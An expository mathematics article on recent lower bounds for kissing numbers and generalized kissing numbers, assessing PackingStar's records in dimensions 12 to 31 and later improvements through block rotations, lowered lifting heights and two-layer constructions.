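A simple counting argument proves more than the evidence originally offered. With subsets of a fixed size and the standard height, the total depends only on the multiplier and the number of auxiliary vectors. In k new coordinates, the multiplier is at most two thirds of the kissing number K(k), and the number of auxiliary vectors is at most K(k). Since K(2) = 6 and K(4) = 24, the template is provably the best of its kind in dimensions 26 and 28. It is also the best in dimensions 29, 30 and 31 unless a kissing configuration with more than 40, 72 or 126 vectors exists in dimension 5, 6 or 7, respectively.

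In dimension 27 the conjecture is false. Two thirds of K(3) = 12 is 8, and PackingStar's multiplier is 7. The twelve vectors with two coordinates ±1 and one coordinate 0 split completely into triangles:

- (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 1)
- (−1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, −1, −1)
- (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, 1), (−1, −1, 0)
- (1, 1, 0), (−1, 0, −1), (0, −1, 1)

Hexagons also fail here, because two different planes through the origin always meet in a line and any two of the hexagons formed by these vectors share an opposite pair. As in dimension 7, triangles without their opposites work. The split has four parts, so the multiplier is 12 − 4 = 8. It uses the same twelve vectors, so the 12 auxiliary vectors still fit. With four of PackingStar's disjoint 496-vector subsets, the total is 196,560 + 8 × 496 + 12 = 200,540, which is 496 more than the PackingStar record in that dimension.

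## Dimension 13, dimension 14 and the records for tighter angles

In dimension 13, PackingStar's largest configuration has 1,146 spheres. This is 16 more than in the rational configuration of 1971 but 8 fewer than in the irrational one of 1999, so it does not improve the lower bound of 1,154 for K(13).

The abstract of the February version describes "the first breakthrough beyond rational structures from 1971". This is easy to misread, because the claim holds only among rational configurations. Ma and colleagues argue that rational cosines are valuable because they allow exact checks. The advantage is small, because exact arithmetic also handles square roots, which occur in all of PackingStar's records in dimensions 25 to 31.

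### How the 1,146 spheres fit together

The configuration's structure was more useful than its size because it led to a construction that works in several dimensions. The construction divides the 13 coordinates into groups of six and seven. It starts from the best known kissing configurations in dimensions 6 and 7, which have 72 and 126 vectors, and splits each into nine crosses. A cross is a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors together with their opposites. Each cross has 8 vectors in dimension 6 and 14 in dimension 7.

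Match each cross in dimension 6 with one in dimension 7. For every x in a cross and every y in its partner, form the vector (x/√2, y/√2). This gives 9 × 8 × 14 = 1,008 unit vectors. The cosine between two of them is the average of the cosine between their x parts and the cosine between their y parts:

- If both parts differ, each of the two cosines is at most 1/2, and so is the average.
- If one part is the same, it contributes 1. The other parts then lie in the same cross, so their cosine is at most 0 and the average is again at most 1/2.

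Of the remaining 138 vectors, 54 lie wholly in the first six coordinates and 84 wholly in the last seven. Such a vector w has cosine (w·x)/√2 or (w·y)/√2 with the paired vectors, so it must be at least 45 degrees from each of the 72 vectors x or each of the 126 vectors y, respectively.

In dimension 7 this is easy to check. The 126 vectors can be written with either one coordinate ±2 or four coordinates ±1, and zeros elsewhere. The 84 extra vectors have two coordinates ±1 and zeros elsewhere. The two kinds have lengths 2 and √2 respectively, and the largest inner product between them is 2. The largest cosine is therefore 1/√2, so the smallest angle between the two kinds is 45 degrees.

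Ma and colleagues call this construction the fiber tensor product. It also reproduces the best known configurations in several other dimensions:

| Dimension | Split | Paired vectors | Extra vectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 + 4 | 3 × 8 × 8 = 192 | 24 + 24 | 240 |
| 12 | 6 + 6 | 5 × 12 × 12 = 720 | 60 + 60 | 840 |
| 13 | 6 + 7 | 9 × 8 × 14 = 1,008 | 54 + 84 | 1,146 |
| 14 | 7 + 7 | 9 × 14 × 14 = 1,764 | 84 + 84 | 1,932 |
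| 16 | 8 + 8 | 15 × 16 × 16 = 3,840 | 240 + 240 | 4,320 |

Dimension 13 is the only one in the table where the total falls short of the best known bound.

PackingStar also found a version in which the 1,008 paired vectors include no opposite pairs. In this version, the 72 vectors in dimension 6 split into eight blocks of nine instead of nine crosses. Each block consists of three equilateral triangles in mutually perpendicular planes. The construction uses only eight of the nine crosses in dimension 7, and the number of paired vectors is still 8 × 9 × 14 = 1,008.

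No paired vector (x, y) has its opposite, (−x, −y), in the set. The cross that contains y also contains −y, but the block that contains x does not contain −x, because an equilateral triangle has no opposite vectors. The cosine −3/4 appears in this version because two x parts can be corners of the same triangle while their y parts are opposite, which gives an average of (−1/2 − 1)/2 = −3/4. In both versions, each of the 1,008 spheres touches 98 of the others.

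### More than 6,000 configurations in dimension 14

Ma and colleagues report over 6,000 new configurations in dimension 14, where two configurations count as different if no rotation or reflection turns one into the other. All of them have 1,932 spheres, the lower bound Ganzhinov had already reached in 2022, so they do not improve K(14). The February version of the paper describes its thousands of variants as reaching the current lower bounds.

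Part of the variety probably comes from the choices the fiber tensor product leaves open, such as how to match the blocks and which extra vectors to add. Blocks made of triangles give further versions, and many variants contain the cosine −3/4. But the product cannot produce some other configurations that Ma and colleagues found with the same division of coordinates.

Alternative configurations of the same size can still lead to records. In dimensions 17 to 21, Cohn and Li started with configurations that were no larger than Leech's but had bigger holes. PackingStar's configurations could likewise have room for vectors with cosines outside the permitted list. Ma and colleagues hope that the collection will lead to larger configurations, but they do not report one.

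### Spheres that touch two, three or four others

The other records are for the generalized kissing number K(n, α) with α = 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. These are the limits for spheres that touch two, three or four mutually touching central spheres, respectively. The step that turns 1/2 into 1/3 turns any limit α into (α − α²)/(1 − α²) = α/(1 + α) and lowers the dimension by one.

If equal spheres are centred at all the points of the Leech lattice, each sphere touches 196,560 others. Two touching spheres have 4,600 common neighbours, three mutually touching spheres have 891, and four have 336. These counts give K(23, 1/3) ≥ 4,600, K(22, 1/4) ≥ 891 and K(21, 1/5) ≥ 336.

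The long revision lists seven improvements:

| Dimension n | Limit α | Central spheres | Old bound | New bound | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1/3 | 2 | 240 | 252 | 5.0% |
| 17 | 1/3 | 2 | 546 | 578 | 5.9% |
| 18 | 1/3 | 2 | 672 | 704 | 4.8% |
| 12 | 1/4 | 3 | 79 | 81 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 1/4 | 3 | 378 | 405 | 7.1% |
| 21 | 1/4 | 3 | 554 | 567 | 2.3% |
| 22 | 1/5 | 4 | 338 | 352 | 4.1% |

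The spheres are in a space of higher dimension than n. For example, the 578 vectors in dimension 17 describe 578 spheres in dimension 18 that all touch the same two spheres.

Six of the seven increases are proportionally larger than any PackingStar achieved for the ordinary kissing number, but the old bounds were probably easier to beat. The value 79 comes from *Table of spherical codes* (Cohn, 2024), which lists the best configurations known to its author with up to 1,024 points in up to 32 dimensions. Mathematicians have studied few of these many cases as closely as the ordinary kissing number.

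In the long revision, Ma and colleagues improved 25 more bounds for other cosine limits by taking lower-dimensional slices of configurations related to the Leech lattice and adding vectors in the holes. Two of the bounds rose by about a third, from 768 to 1,026 in dimension 17 with limit 5/13 and from 869 to 1,155 in dimension 18 with limit 3/8.

### 252 vectors in dimension 14

The configuration of 252 vectors uses the same nine crosses in dimension 7 as the configuration of 1,146 spheres. It also uses seven sets of three positions, drawn from positions 1 to 7, such that any two sets share exactly one. One choice is {1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7} and {1,3,7}.

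Each of the first 56 vectors has ±1/√3 in the three positions of one set and zeros in the other eleven coordinates. There are seven sets and eight choices of sign for each, which gives 56 vectors. Two vectors on different sets have one nonzero position in common, so their cosine is ±1/3. Two vectors on the same set differ in at least one sign, so their cosine is at most (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

The other 196 vectors use seven of the nine crosses, one for each of the first seven coordinates. For each coordinate i and each x in its cross, take the two vectors with ±1/√3 in position i, zeros in the other six of the first seven positions, and √(2/3)·x in the last seven. This gives 7 × 14 × 2 = 196 vectors. Their cosines also stay within the limit:

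- With one of the 56, the cosine is 0 or ±1/3.
- For two vectors with the same i and the same x, it is −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3.
- For two vectors with the same i and different x, it is at most 1/3 + 0.
- For two vectors with different i, only the last seven coordinates contribute, and the cosine is at most 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

The long revision calls this "Cohn's construction", so Cohn seems to have supplied the explanation of the configuration. Different ways of assigning crosses to coordinates give three different antipodal configurations. PackingStar also found configurations of 252 vectors that the construction does not produce. These are not antipodal and have the additional cosine −2/3.

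### 578 as two copies of 288 and two poles

The configuration in dimension 17 is simpler to describe. It is built mainly from the 288-vector configuration in dimension 16 that Cohn and his co-authors lifted in 2011. Those 288 vectors have cosine limit 1/4 and form nine crosses of 32 vectors each, where any two vectors from different crosses have cosine ±1/4. Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst proved in *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds* (2024) that several arrangements of this type are optimal. According to Ma and colleagues, the 288-vector configuration is one of them, so K(16, 1/4) = 288.

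Two copies of this configuration, A and B, are placed at heights 1/3 and −1/3 in the 17th coordinate, with their first 16 coordinates multiplied by √(8/9) to keep the vectors at length 1. Adding the two poles at heights 1 and −1 gives 288 + 288 + 2 = 578 vectors.

Two vectors in the same layer have cosine at most 8/9 × 1/4 + 1/9 = 1/3, and each pole has cosine ±1/3 with every vector in the layers. For a in A and b in B, the cosine is (8/9)(a·b) − 1/9, which is at most 1/3 exactly when a·b is at most 1/2. So A and B must together form an ordinary kissing configuration of 576 vectors. The best known configuration in dimension 16, with 4,320 vectors, contains suitable copies of 288 vectors each. Ma and colleagues showed by computer search that at most 12 copies fit into it without overlapping, although 15 copies would have the same total number of vectors as the configuration.

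The February version calls the optimality of the 288 vectors strong evidence that 578 is "very likely optimal". That optimality does imply that neither layer can be larger, because any vectors at height exactly 1/3 project to a configuration in dimension 16 with cosine limit 1/4. But a better configuration might have vectors at other heights, or no poles. Ma and colleagues have not proved optimality in dimension 17, even for a fixed list of cosines.

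### From 81 to 405 to 567

The three records for α = 1/4 all use only the cosines −1/2, −1/8 and 1/4. Each configuration also fits inside the 891 vectors in dimension 22 that come from the Leech lattice.

The chain begins with the Schläfli configuration, a classical set of 27 vectors in dimension 6 with cosines −1/2 and 1/4. The most symmetric configuration of 81 vectors combines it with an equilateral triangle. Each vector x among the 27 and each corner t of the triangle together give one new vector, whose coordinates are the products of every coordinate of x with every coordinate of t. This gives 27 × 3 = 81 vectors with 6 × 2 = 12 coordinates each.

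The cosine between two such vectors is the product of the cosines of their parts. The possible products are 1 × (−1/2) = −1/2, (−1/2) × (−1/2) = 1/4, and 1/4 × (−1/2) = −1/8, together with the original values −1/2 and 1/4, so the cosine never exceeds 1/4.

PackingStar found at least 31 different configurations of 81 vectors. In all of them, each vector has 12 neighbours at cosine −1/2, 32 at −1/8 and 36 at 1/4. Most lack the large symmetry group of the version built from a triangle, so symmetry alone cannot explain this regularity.

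Larger slices of the 891 vectors give the other two records. A suitable 20-dimensional slice contains 405 vectors. Three 21-dimensional slices each contain these 405 and another 162, for a total of 567 per slice. The three groups of 162 do not overlap, so together with the 405 they make up the whole configuration (405 + 3 × 162 = 891).

The February version says that several of these discoveries "fundamentally challenge long-held antipodal paradigms". This is an overstatement for the chain, because neither the 27-vector configuration nor the 891-vector one contains a pair with cosine −1, and both were known long before PackingStar.

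Ma and colleagues used the same pattern to find a configuration of 142,155 vectors in dimension 78, also with α = 1/4. They predicted its size by assuming that it consists of 3,510 overlapping copies of the 891-vector configuration, with each vector in 22 copies, which gives 3,510 × 891/22 = 142,155. They then built it from Fi22, one of the 26 sporadic groups, which are the finite simple groups outside the regular families. It is not the largest possible configuration, because they found holes with room for more vectors. They proved that it is optimal among configurations whose cosines come from a list of five values and in which every vector has at least 154 neighbours at cosine −1/2.

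### What the optimality theorems prove

The long revision proves that 81, 405, 567 and 352 are the largest possible sizes in their dimensions for configurations with the same cosines. Ma and colleagues used a three-point bound, which extends Delsarte's method from pairs of vectors to triples, and computed it with 256-bit precision.

For α = 1/4 there is also a short proof by Delsarte's original method, which the revision gives as well. Take the polynomial

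p(t) = (t − 1/4)(t + 1/8)(t + 1/2) = t³ + (3/8)t² − (3/32)t − 1/64.

It is zero at all three permitted cosines. If we apply it to every entry of the Gram matrix of N vectors, only the diagonal contributes, and the total is N·p(1) = 81N/64. The total is also at least N² times the average value of p(t) when t is one coordinate of a random unit vector. (This needs the other coefficients in the Gegenbauer expansion to be non-negative, which they are below dimension 24.) The odd powers of t average to zero and t² averages to 1/n, so the average of p is 3/(8n) − 1/64 = (24 − n)/(64n). Therefore

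N ≤ 81n/(24 − n).

| Dimension | 6 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 27 | 81 | 135 | 243 | 405 | 567 | 891 |

Configurations of exactly these sizes exist in all seven dimensions.

The proof works for any configuration in which p is zero or negative at every cosine between different vectors. For cosines below 1/4, p is positive only between −1/2 and −1/8. So a configuration with more than 81, 405 or 567 vectors, depending on the dimension, would need at least one cosine strictly inside that interval.

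In dimension 18, the maximum for the three permitted cosines is 243 vectors. But the 288 vectors from dimension 16 also fit in dimension 18, with zeros in the two new coordinates, and they satisfy the same limit of 1/4. The bound of 243 doesn't apply to them because some pairs have cosine −1/4, which is not one of the three. A maximum proved only for certain cosines is therefore weak evidence that a configuration is the best overall.

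This matters most in dimension 12. One table in the long revision marks the 81-vector configuration as not optimal when other cosines are allowed, but gives no larger one. Either the mark is a mistake, or a larger configuration exists and 81 should not be the record.

### The 352 vectors in dimension 22

The record for α = 1/5 is a much older configuration. Its only cosines are −1, −1/5 and 1/5. Each vector defines a line through the origin, and any two of these lines meet at the same angle, about 78.5 degrees. Mathematicians call such lines equiangular and have studied since the 1940s how many can exist in each dimension. Lemmens and Seidel's 1973 work gives a maximum of 176 in dimension 22. Taking both unit vectors on each line gives 2 × 176 = 352 vectors.

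The upper bound of 176 has a short proof. Choose one unit vector on each of N lines. The squares of the entries in their Gram matrix add up to N + N(N − 1)/25. In n dimensions the sum of these squares is always at least N²/n, so

N + N(N − 1)/25 ≥ N²/22.

Solving for N gives

N ≤ 22(1 − 1/25)/(1 − 22/25) = 176.

A configuration with cosines −1 and ±1/5 has at most two vectors on each line and at most 176 lines, so the new record, with 352 vectors, must consist of both vectors on each of 176 equiangular lines.

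The lines are also easy to construct from the 759 sets of eight positions that appear in the Leech lattice. Any two of these sets share 0, 2 or 4 positions, and 176 of them contain the first position but not the second. Deleting the first position from each of those leaves 176 sets of seven among the other 22 positions, and any two of these share 1 or 3 positions.

Each set gives a vector with 1 − s in its seven positions and −s in the other 15, where s = (7 − √5)/22, about 0.217. If two sets share m positions, the inner product of their vectors is m − 14s + 22s², which equals m − 2 for this value of s. A vector's inner product with itself is therefore 7 − 2 = 5, and with any other vector it is 3 − 2 = 1 or 1 − 2 = −1, so the cosines between different vectors are exactly ±1/5.

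The classical inequality proves more than the theorem in the long revision. It requires only that each squared cosine be at most 1/25, which is true when one vector is taken from each opposite pair in any antipodal configuration with limit 1/5. So 352 is the maximum for all such configurations in dimension 22, whatever their exact cosines. A larger configuration with the same limit would have to include at least one vector without its opposite.

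The old bound of 338 was below the 352 already known in 1973. The 338 vectors are the 336 from the Leech lattice in dimension 21 plus two opposite vectors along a new axis. Researchers on equiangular lines and compilers of general tables had apparently not compared their results. Such a comparison does not improve the bound in dimension 21, where the maximum of 126 equiangular lines gives 252 vectors, fewer than the 336 from the Leech lattice.

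The credit for the 352 changed between versions. The February version marks it as a human-improved construction inspired by PackingStar's results. The long revision lists it among the configurations PackingStar discovered, but acknowledges that it was already known as an equiangular tight frame, a set of equiangular lines that reaches the bound above. Ma and colleagues corrected a table, and they describe this contribution fairly, saying only that nobody had recognised the configuration as a record for α = 1/5.

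### Other entries with older sources

The 567 vectors in dimension 21 also follow from an older configuration. The long revision lists a set of 2,816 vectors in dimension 22 with cosines −1, 0 and ±1/3, and cites 1977 work by Delsarte, Jean-Marie Goethals and Seidel. For any fixed vector v in this set, the squared cosines between v and all the vectors in the set add up to 2,816/22 = 128. The vectors v and −v contribute 2. If k vectors have cosine 1/3 with v, their opposites have cosine −1/3, and together they contribute 2k/9. So 2 + 2k/9 = 128, and k = 567.

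Removing the components along v from these 567 vectors lowers the limit from 1/3 to 1/4, as in the step from two central spheres to three. A cosine c between two of the vectors becomes (c − 1/9)/(8/9), so 1/3, 0 and −1/3 become 1/4, −1/8 and −1/2. This gives 567 vectors in dimension 21 with the same three cosines as PackingStar's configuration. Ma and colleagues think that the configuration of this size is unique, in which case this one and PackingStar's are the same. The published record, which they take from a 1995 paper by Ericson and Zinoviev, was 554, but anyone could have derived the bound of 567 since 1977.

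The case is less clear for the 81 and 405 vectors. Both sets can be built from classical parts, but a construction that looks obvious in hindsight may never have been published. The same is true of the 578 vectors, whose two layers were already known, although their combination seems to be new.

### How the count reaches 15

Ma and colleagues reach their total of 15 improved bounds by adding three groups:

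- seven ordinary kissing numbers, in dimensions 25 to 31
- one rational configuration, in dimension 13
- seven generalized kissing numbers, in dimensions 12, 14, 17, 18, 20, 21 and 22

The total does not include the configuration in dimension 78, which appears in the same table, or the 25 improvements from slices.

The entry for dimension 13 improves a bound only if rational configurations count as a separate category. Without it, there are 14 new bounds. Also excluding the configuration of 352 vectors, which was known by 1973, leaves 13. Whether the bound of 567 vectors is new depends on the definition, since the 1977 configuration implied it but nobody seems to have stated it. A strict count excludes it too, leaving 12.

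## How the seven records were overtaken from September 2026

In September 2026, Takhanov and Yun of Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan improved all seven of PackingStar's records in dimensions 25 to 31. They moved some of the vectors in PackingStar's configurations and fitted in a total of 15 more spheres across the seven dimensions.

| Dimension | PackingStar | Takhanov and Yun | Gain | What they moved |
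|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,056 | 197,058 | 2 | lifted vectors, to a lower height |
| 26 | 198,550 | 198,552 | 2 | lifted and auxiliary vectors, as one block |
| 27 | 200,044 | 200,046 | 2 | lifted and auxiliary vectors, as one block |
| 28 | 204,520 | 204,522 | 2 | lifted and auxiliary vectors, as one block |
| 29 | 209,496 | 209,497 | 1 | lifted and auxiliary vectors, as one block |
| 30 | 220,440 | 220,442 | 2 | lifted vectors, in two steps |
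| 31 | 238,350 | 238,354 | 4 | only the new coordinates of the lifted vectors |

By the end of the month, other constructions had gone much further in dimensions 25 and 27.

### Turning one block against the other

The method exploits a weakness that Cohn and his co-authors had pointed out in 2011. The unchanged vectors form one block, and the lifted and auxiliary vectors form another. No sphere in one block touches a sphere in the other, because no cosine between the blocks exceeds 1/√6, about 0.408.

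Takhanov and Yun rotated one block of vectors and kept the rest fixed. Rotating a whole block preserves every cosine inside it, so they only had to check the cosines between the rotated and fixed vectors. These start at no more than about 0.408 and must not exceed 0.5. If a rotation moves no unit vector by more than a distance δ, each of these cosines rises by at most δ, so any rotation with δ up to about 0.092 is safe. This allows a turn of about five degrees in any direction.

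A new sphere must be at least 60 degrees from every vector in both blocks. In the original position, vectors of one block cover the gaps in the other. A rotation shifts the two sets of gaps relative to each other, and a sphere fits if a gap in one block overlaps enough with a gap in the other.

A rotation in dimension 26 has 325 independent parameters, so finding a good one calls for a computer. The program searched for the rotation and the new vector x at the same time. It repeatedly solved a linear approximation of the problem that holds for small changes, then took a small step. Once x fitted, the program fixed the rotation and tried −x, which also fitted in dimensions 26, 27 and 28, but not in 29.

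In all four dimensions, the search used up almost all of the slack between the blocks, where the largest cosine is now above 0.4999. The new spheres touch only the central sphere, since their largest cosine with any other vector is about 0.458 in dimension 27 and 0.491 in dimension 29.

### Both poles in dimension 25

The rotation search found nothing in dimension 25, but a simpler change worked there, and its proof needs no computer.

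With one new coordinate, each vector u in the compatible subset has two lifted copies, (√(1 − h²)·u, h) and (√(1 − h²)·u, −h). The 2011 construction set the height h to 1/√3, about 0.577, but any height from 1/2 to 1/√3 gives a kissing configuration, which corresponds to the range of 30 to about 35.3 degrees mentioned earlier. The lower limit on h keeps the cosine between the two copies of a vector, 1 − 2h², from exceeding 1/2.

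The construction then adds the two poles, the vectors with 24 zeros followed by 1 or −1. The poles are opposite each other and perpendicular to every untouched vector. Their cosines with the lifted vectors are h and −h, so they fit when h is at most 1/2. Only h = 1/2 meets all the conditions.

The configuration then has 196,560 − 496 = 196,064 untouched vectors, 2 × 496 = 992 lifted vectors and 2 poles, for a total of 197,058.

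This step does not depend on PackingStar. It gives 196,560 + 488 + 2 = 197,050 with the 488-vector subset of 2016, two more than that year's record, and 197,042 with the 480-vector subset of 2011. The step takes a few lines of algebra, but nobody seems to have published it in the 15 years after the lifting construction appeared.

### Dimensions 30 and 31

In dimension 31, Takhanov and Yun rotated only the seven new coordinates of the lifted vectors. This preserves the angles among the lifted vectors and between lifted and untouched vectors. The 126 auxiliary vectors do not move, so the rotated directions must remain at least 30 degrees from each of them.

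The gaps between the auxiliary vectors provide the places for new spheres. In the seven new coordinates, the deepest gaps lie in 56 directions, each with cosine 1/√3 to its nearest auxiliary vectors. Each such direction v, combined with a unit vector u in the 24 old coordinates, gives the two vectors (u/2, (√3/2)·v) and (−u/2, (√3/2)·v).

- Their cosine with an auxiliary vector is at most √3/2 × 1/√3 = 1/2.
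- Their cosine with an untouched vector is at most 1/2, because their part in the old coordinates has length 1/2.
- Their cosine with each other is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2.

Only the lifted vectors can still block them. The computer found a rotation that leaves two opposite gaps free. Each of these gaps has its own u and takes two spheres. The other 54 gaps remain unused.

Neither method was enough in dimension 30, where some of the auxiliary spheres touch lifted ones. The search first rotated the new coordinates of the lifted vectors to break these contacts. It then rotated the whole lifted block by as much as 15 degrees, which made room for two opposite spheres. Takhanov and Yun proved that such a large rotation could make spheres overlap only when an unchanged vector and a lifted one come from two touching Leech lattice vectors, and they checked all of those pairs.

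### Lifting vectors that are not in the lattice

Lowering the height to 1/2 in dimension 25 also means that lifted vectors on the same side no longer touch, because any two of them have cosine at most 7/16. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that each of the 496 pairs can move independently. The direction of each lifted vector's head, its part in the 24 old coordinates, can shift by any distance below 1/24 without causing an overlap. In every lifting construction from 2011 to PackingStar, the heads pointed in the direction of Leech lattice vectors, but they do not need to.

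The much larger configurations of late September use this freedom. Yang and colleagues credit a configuration of 197,579 spheres in dimension 25 to Alexey Kravatskiy, who keeps a public collection of new bounds for dimensions 18 to 96 on the code-sharing site GitHub. They credit another, of 201,566 spheres in dimension 27, to the GitHub contributor Lindow. Their own system, a team of AI agents called Qiushi Engine that was developed at Zhejiang University, added one sphere to each, reaching 197,580 and 201,567.

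The main idea in dimension 25 is short enough to check by hand. It uses the Leech lattice, scaled so that its shortest vectors have squared length 4 and its next-shortest vectors have squared length 6. At this scale, inner products between different vectors in the configuration may not exceed 2. If v is one of the next-shortest vectors, its inner product with any shortest vector is a whole number from −3 to 3, and exactly 552 shortest vectors u satisfy u·v = −3.

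Each of these 552 vectors touches 275 of the others, so they are far from being a compatible subset. However, they all have the same component along v. Shrinking this common component pushes them apart. Replace each u by the head x = u + tv, where t = (3 − √3)/6, about 0.211. Then

- x·x = 4 − 6t + 6t² = 3,
- x·x′ = u·u′ − 6t + 6t² = u·u′ − 1, which is at most 1, for two different heads x and x′.

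Each head gives two lifted vectors, (x, 1) and (x, −1), of squared length 4. Lifted vectors from two different heads on the same side have inner product at most 1 + 1 = 2. The two lifted vectors from one head have inner product 3 − 1 = 2. The poles, (0, 2) and (0, −2), have inner product 2 or −2 with every lifted vector.

The last step is to check the untouched vectors. Let z be one of them, so that z·x = z·u + t(z·v). If z·u = 2, then u − z is also a shortest vector of the lattice, and its inner product with v is at least −3. Since u·v = −3, z·v is at most 0, so z·x is at most 2. If z·u is at most 1, then z·x is at most 1 + 3t, about 1.63.

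All 552 vectors now lie outside the 24-dimensional space, which leaves a gap in the direction of −v. The vector of length 2 in that direction fits because its inner product is at most 4/√6 (about 1.63) with the remaining lattice vectors and √2 with the lifted ones. The total is 196,560 + 552 + 3 = 197,115, already 57 more than Takhanov and Yun's construction gives.

The block has a classical structure. Completely removing the component along v leaves the two unit vectors on each of 276 equiangular lines in dimension 23, with cosines ±1/5. These lines are the 23-dimensional counterpart of the 176 lines that make up PackingStar's record for α = 1/5.

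Kravatskiy's configuration contains this block, the two poles and the vector in the direction of −v. It has another 464 heads, making 1,016 in all, and replaces 1,016 lattice vectors. The total is 196,560 + 1,016 + 3 = 197,579 spheres, 521 more than the version with 496 lattice vectors and two poles.

Qiushi Engine made room for one more vector by tilting 552 untouched vectors, those whose inner product with v is +3, slightly into the new dimension. It applied the same rotation to all of them, which preserves the angles between them. A new vector then fits on the other side of the 24-dimensional space and touches all 552. One lifted vector was too close to the new vector and another was too close to the tilted ones, so the system replaced both. Yang and colleagues prove that a move of this kind must change at least two lifted vectors to admit this new one. They verified the remaining pairs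 with interval arithmetic, which tracks guaranteed upper and lower limits for every rounded number.

### Four triangles and a second layer in dimension 27

The split into four triangles given earlier improves PackingStar's configuration in dimension 27 because it needs four compatible subsets instead of five. The number of lifted vectors stays the same, but 496 more lattice vectors remain in place, which gives 196,560 + 8 × 496 + 12 = 200,540 spheres.

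Yang and colleagues publish this configuration with four of PackingStar's subsets. They also prove that the configuration, including all twelve auxiliary vectors, is the best possible with these directions and subsets of this size. The proof uses the same limit of three copies per lattice vector that caps the multiplier at two thirds of the number of directions.

Further improvement required better heads. The shift that worked in dimension 25 also works at the 2011 height, with t = 1/3. The heads u + v/3 then have cosine at most 1/4 with one another, so a block of 552 can replace a 496-vector subset on one triangle. Using several blocks is harder, because heads on different triangles must also have cosine at most 1/2.

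The vector (2/3)·v gives a second type of head. Its squared length is 8/3, the right length for a head at this height. Its inner product with a shortest lattice vector is at most 2/3 × 3 = 2, so it displaces no lattice vector. On a triangle, such a head adds three spheres, whereas one that displaces a lattice vector adds two.

Lindow's configuration has 2,258 heads on the four triangles, about 565 per triangle. Of these, 2,090 displace one lattice vector each and 168 displace none. With the 12 auxiliary vectors, this layer gives

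196,560 + 2 × 2,090 + 3 × 168 + 12 = 201,256.

The second layer lifts more lattice vectors, but to a different height. Each of them becomes an opposite pair at height 1/2 along one of the three new coordinate axes, as in the dimension 25 construction with poles. At this height the lifted vectors cannot overlap with auxiliary ones, whatever their directions. Three conditions remain:

- None of the chosen lattice vectors may already have made way for a head in the first layer.
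- Each must have cosine at most 1/√6 with every head in the first layer. The cosine between lifted vectors in different layers is then at most 0.493.
- Those assigned to the same axis must form a compatible subset.

Each lattice vector in the second layer adds one sphere. Lindow's second layer had 310 vectors, for a total of 201,566 spheres. Qiushi Engine kept the first layer and found a second layer with 311 vectors, divided into groups of 105, 103 and 103. The title of Lindow's contribution describes it as a joint re-optimisation of "the two-layer configuration", so the two-layer idea is probably older.

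The first layer also implies a better bound in dimension 26 than the 198,552 of Takhanov and Yun. The construction keeps the heads from only two of the four triangles and places those triangles as the two halves of a hexagon in two new coordinates. The conditions on the heads stay the same, and the six auxiliary vectors of PackingStar's configuration still fit. The first layer gains 4,684 spheres from its four triangles, so the best two contribute at least half of that, or 2,342. The total is at least 196,560 + 2,342 + 6 = 198,908.

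### What happened to PackingStar's conjectures

Ma and colleagues had suggested in November 2025 that 496 might be the largest possible size for a compatible subset and that the configuration in dimension 25 might therefore be optimal. The two poles were enough to show that the configuration is not optimal, and the gap has since grown to 524 spheres.

The first part is still open. The 552-vector block is not a counterexample, because many of its lattice vectors touch before the shift, and the shifted heads are no longer lattice vectors. But the question now matters less for kissing numbers, because a proof that 496 is the maximum would limit only constructions whose heads are all lattice vectors, and the best known configurations in dimensions 25 and 27 do not have this restriction.

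The 200,540-sphere configuration changes only how the twelve directions are grouped, so it refutes their other conjecture, that PackingStar's template was the best possible within this type of construction.

Takhanov and Yun's additions do not count against this conjecture in the same way, because they rotate blocks or change the height, which takes them outside the original type of construction. They do show that we can infer little about the kissing number from the best construction of that type. In dimension 28, for instance, PackingStar's split is provably the best for subsets of 496 vectors, but two more spheres could still be added to the configuration.

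Much of this work still depends on PackingStar's subsets. In dimension 31, all but four of the 238,354 spheres come from PackingStar's configuration, though some have been moved. The same is true of all but one or two spheres in each of dimensions 28 to 30. The configurations of 197,058 spheres in dimension 25 and 200,540 in dimension 27 also use the subsets. The larger configurations in those two dimensions use other heads, and Yang and colleagues list no PackingStar data among their ingredients.

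Qiushi Engine holds the published records in dimensions 25 and 27 by a single sphere each, but nearly all of the improvement over PackingStar came from Kravatskiy and Lindow's earlier configurations.

### Dimensions 11, 12 and 19

In dimension 11, AI agents raised the lower bound from AlphaEvolve's 593 to 604. They worked on EinsteinArena, a platform where agents submit solutions and build on one another's intermediate results. Ganzhinov had predicted that the record could go beyond 600. Yang and colleagues report that another multi-agent system, The Station, then found exact configurations of the same size and proved theorems about their structure. Kamenetsky used a 604-vector configuration to build a record in dimension 59, and he verified in exact arithmetic that the configuration is antipodal, with 302 opposite pairs.

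The record of 840 in dimension 12 had stood since 1971. In June 2026 Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun raised it to 841 by deforming an 840-sphere arrangement until one more sphere fitted. Earlier that month, Takhanov and Yun had classified a family of 840-sphere arrangements and found 1,579, no two of which are related by a rotation or reflection. As with the records above dimension 24, coordinated movement of a configuration's parts made room where there had long seemed to be none. The new configuration cannot be antipodal, because it has an odd number of spheres.

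In March 2026, *A new lower bound for the kissing number in 19 dimensions* (Ho, 2026) raised Cohn and Li's bound from 11,692 to 11,948. Ho kept their starting set of 10,668 vectors but added 1,280 sign patterns instead of 1,024. The patterns must come from a list of 4,096 that the Golay code supplies, and any two must differ in at least five places.

Some patterns on the list are too close together, differing in only three or four places. Ho divided the list into four parts of 1,024 so that both patterns in each close pair are in the same part. Patterns from different parts are then far enough apart, and it remains only to choose well within each part. Ho's selection averages 320 patterns per part, compared with 256 before. This record was also overtaken by October 2026, when the bound in dimension 19 had reached 12,460 and the bounds in dimensions 18 and 21 had risen to 8,358 and 31,560.

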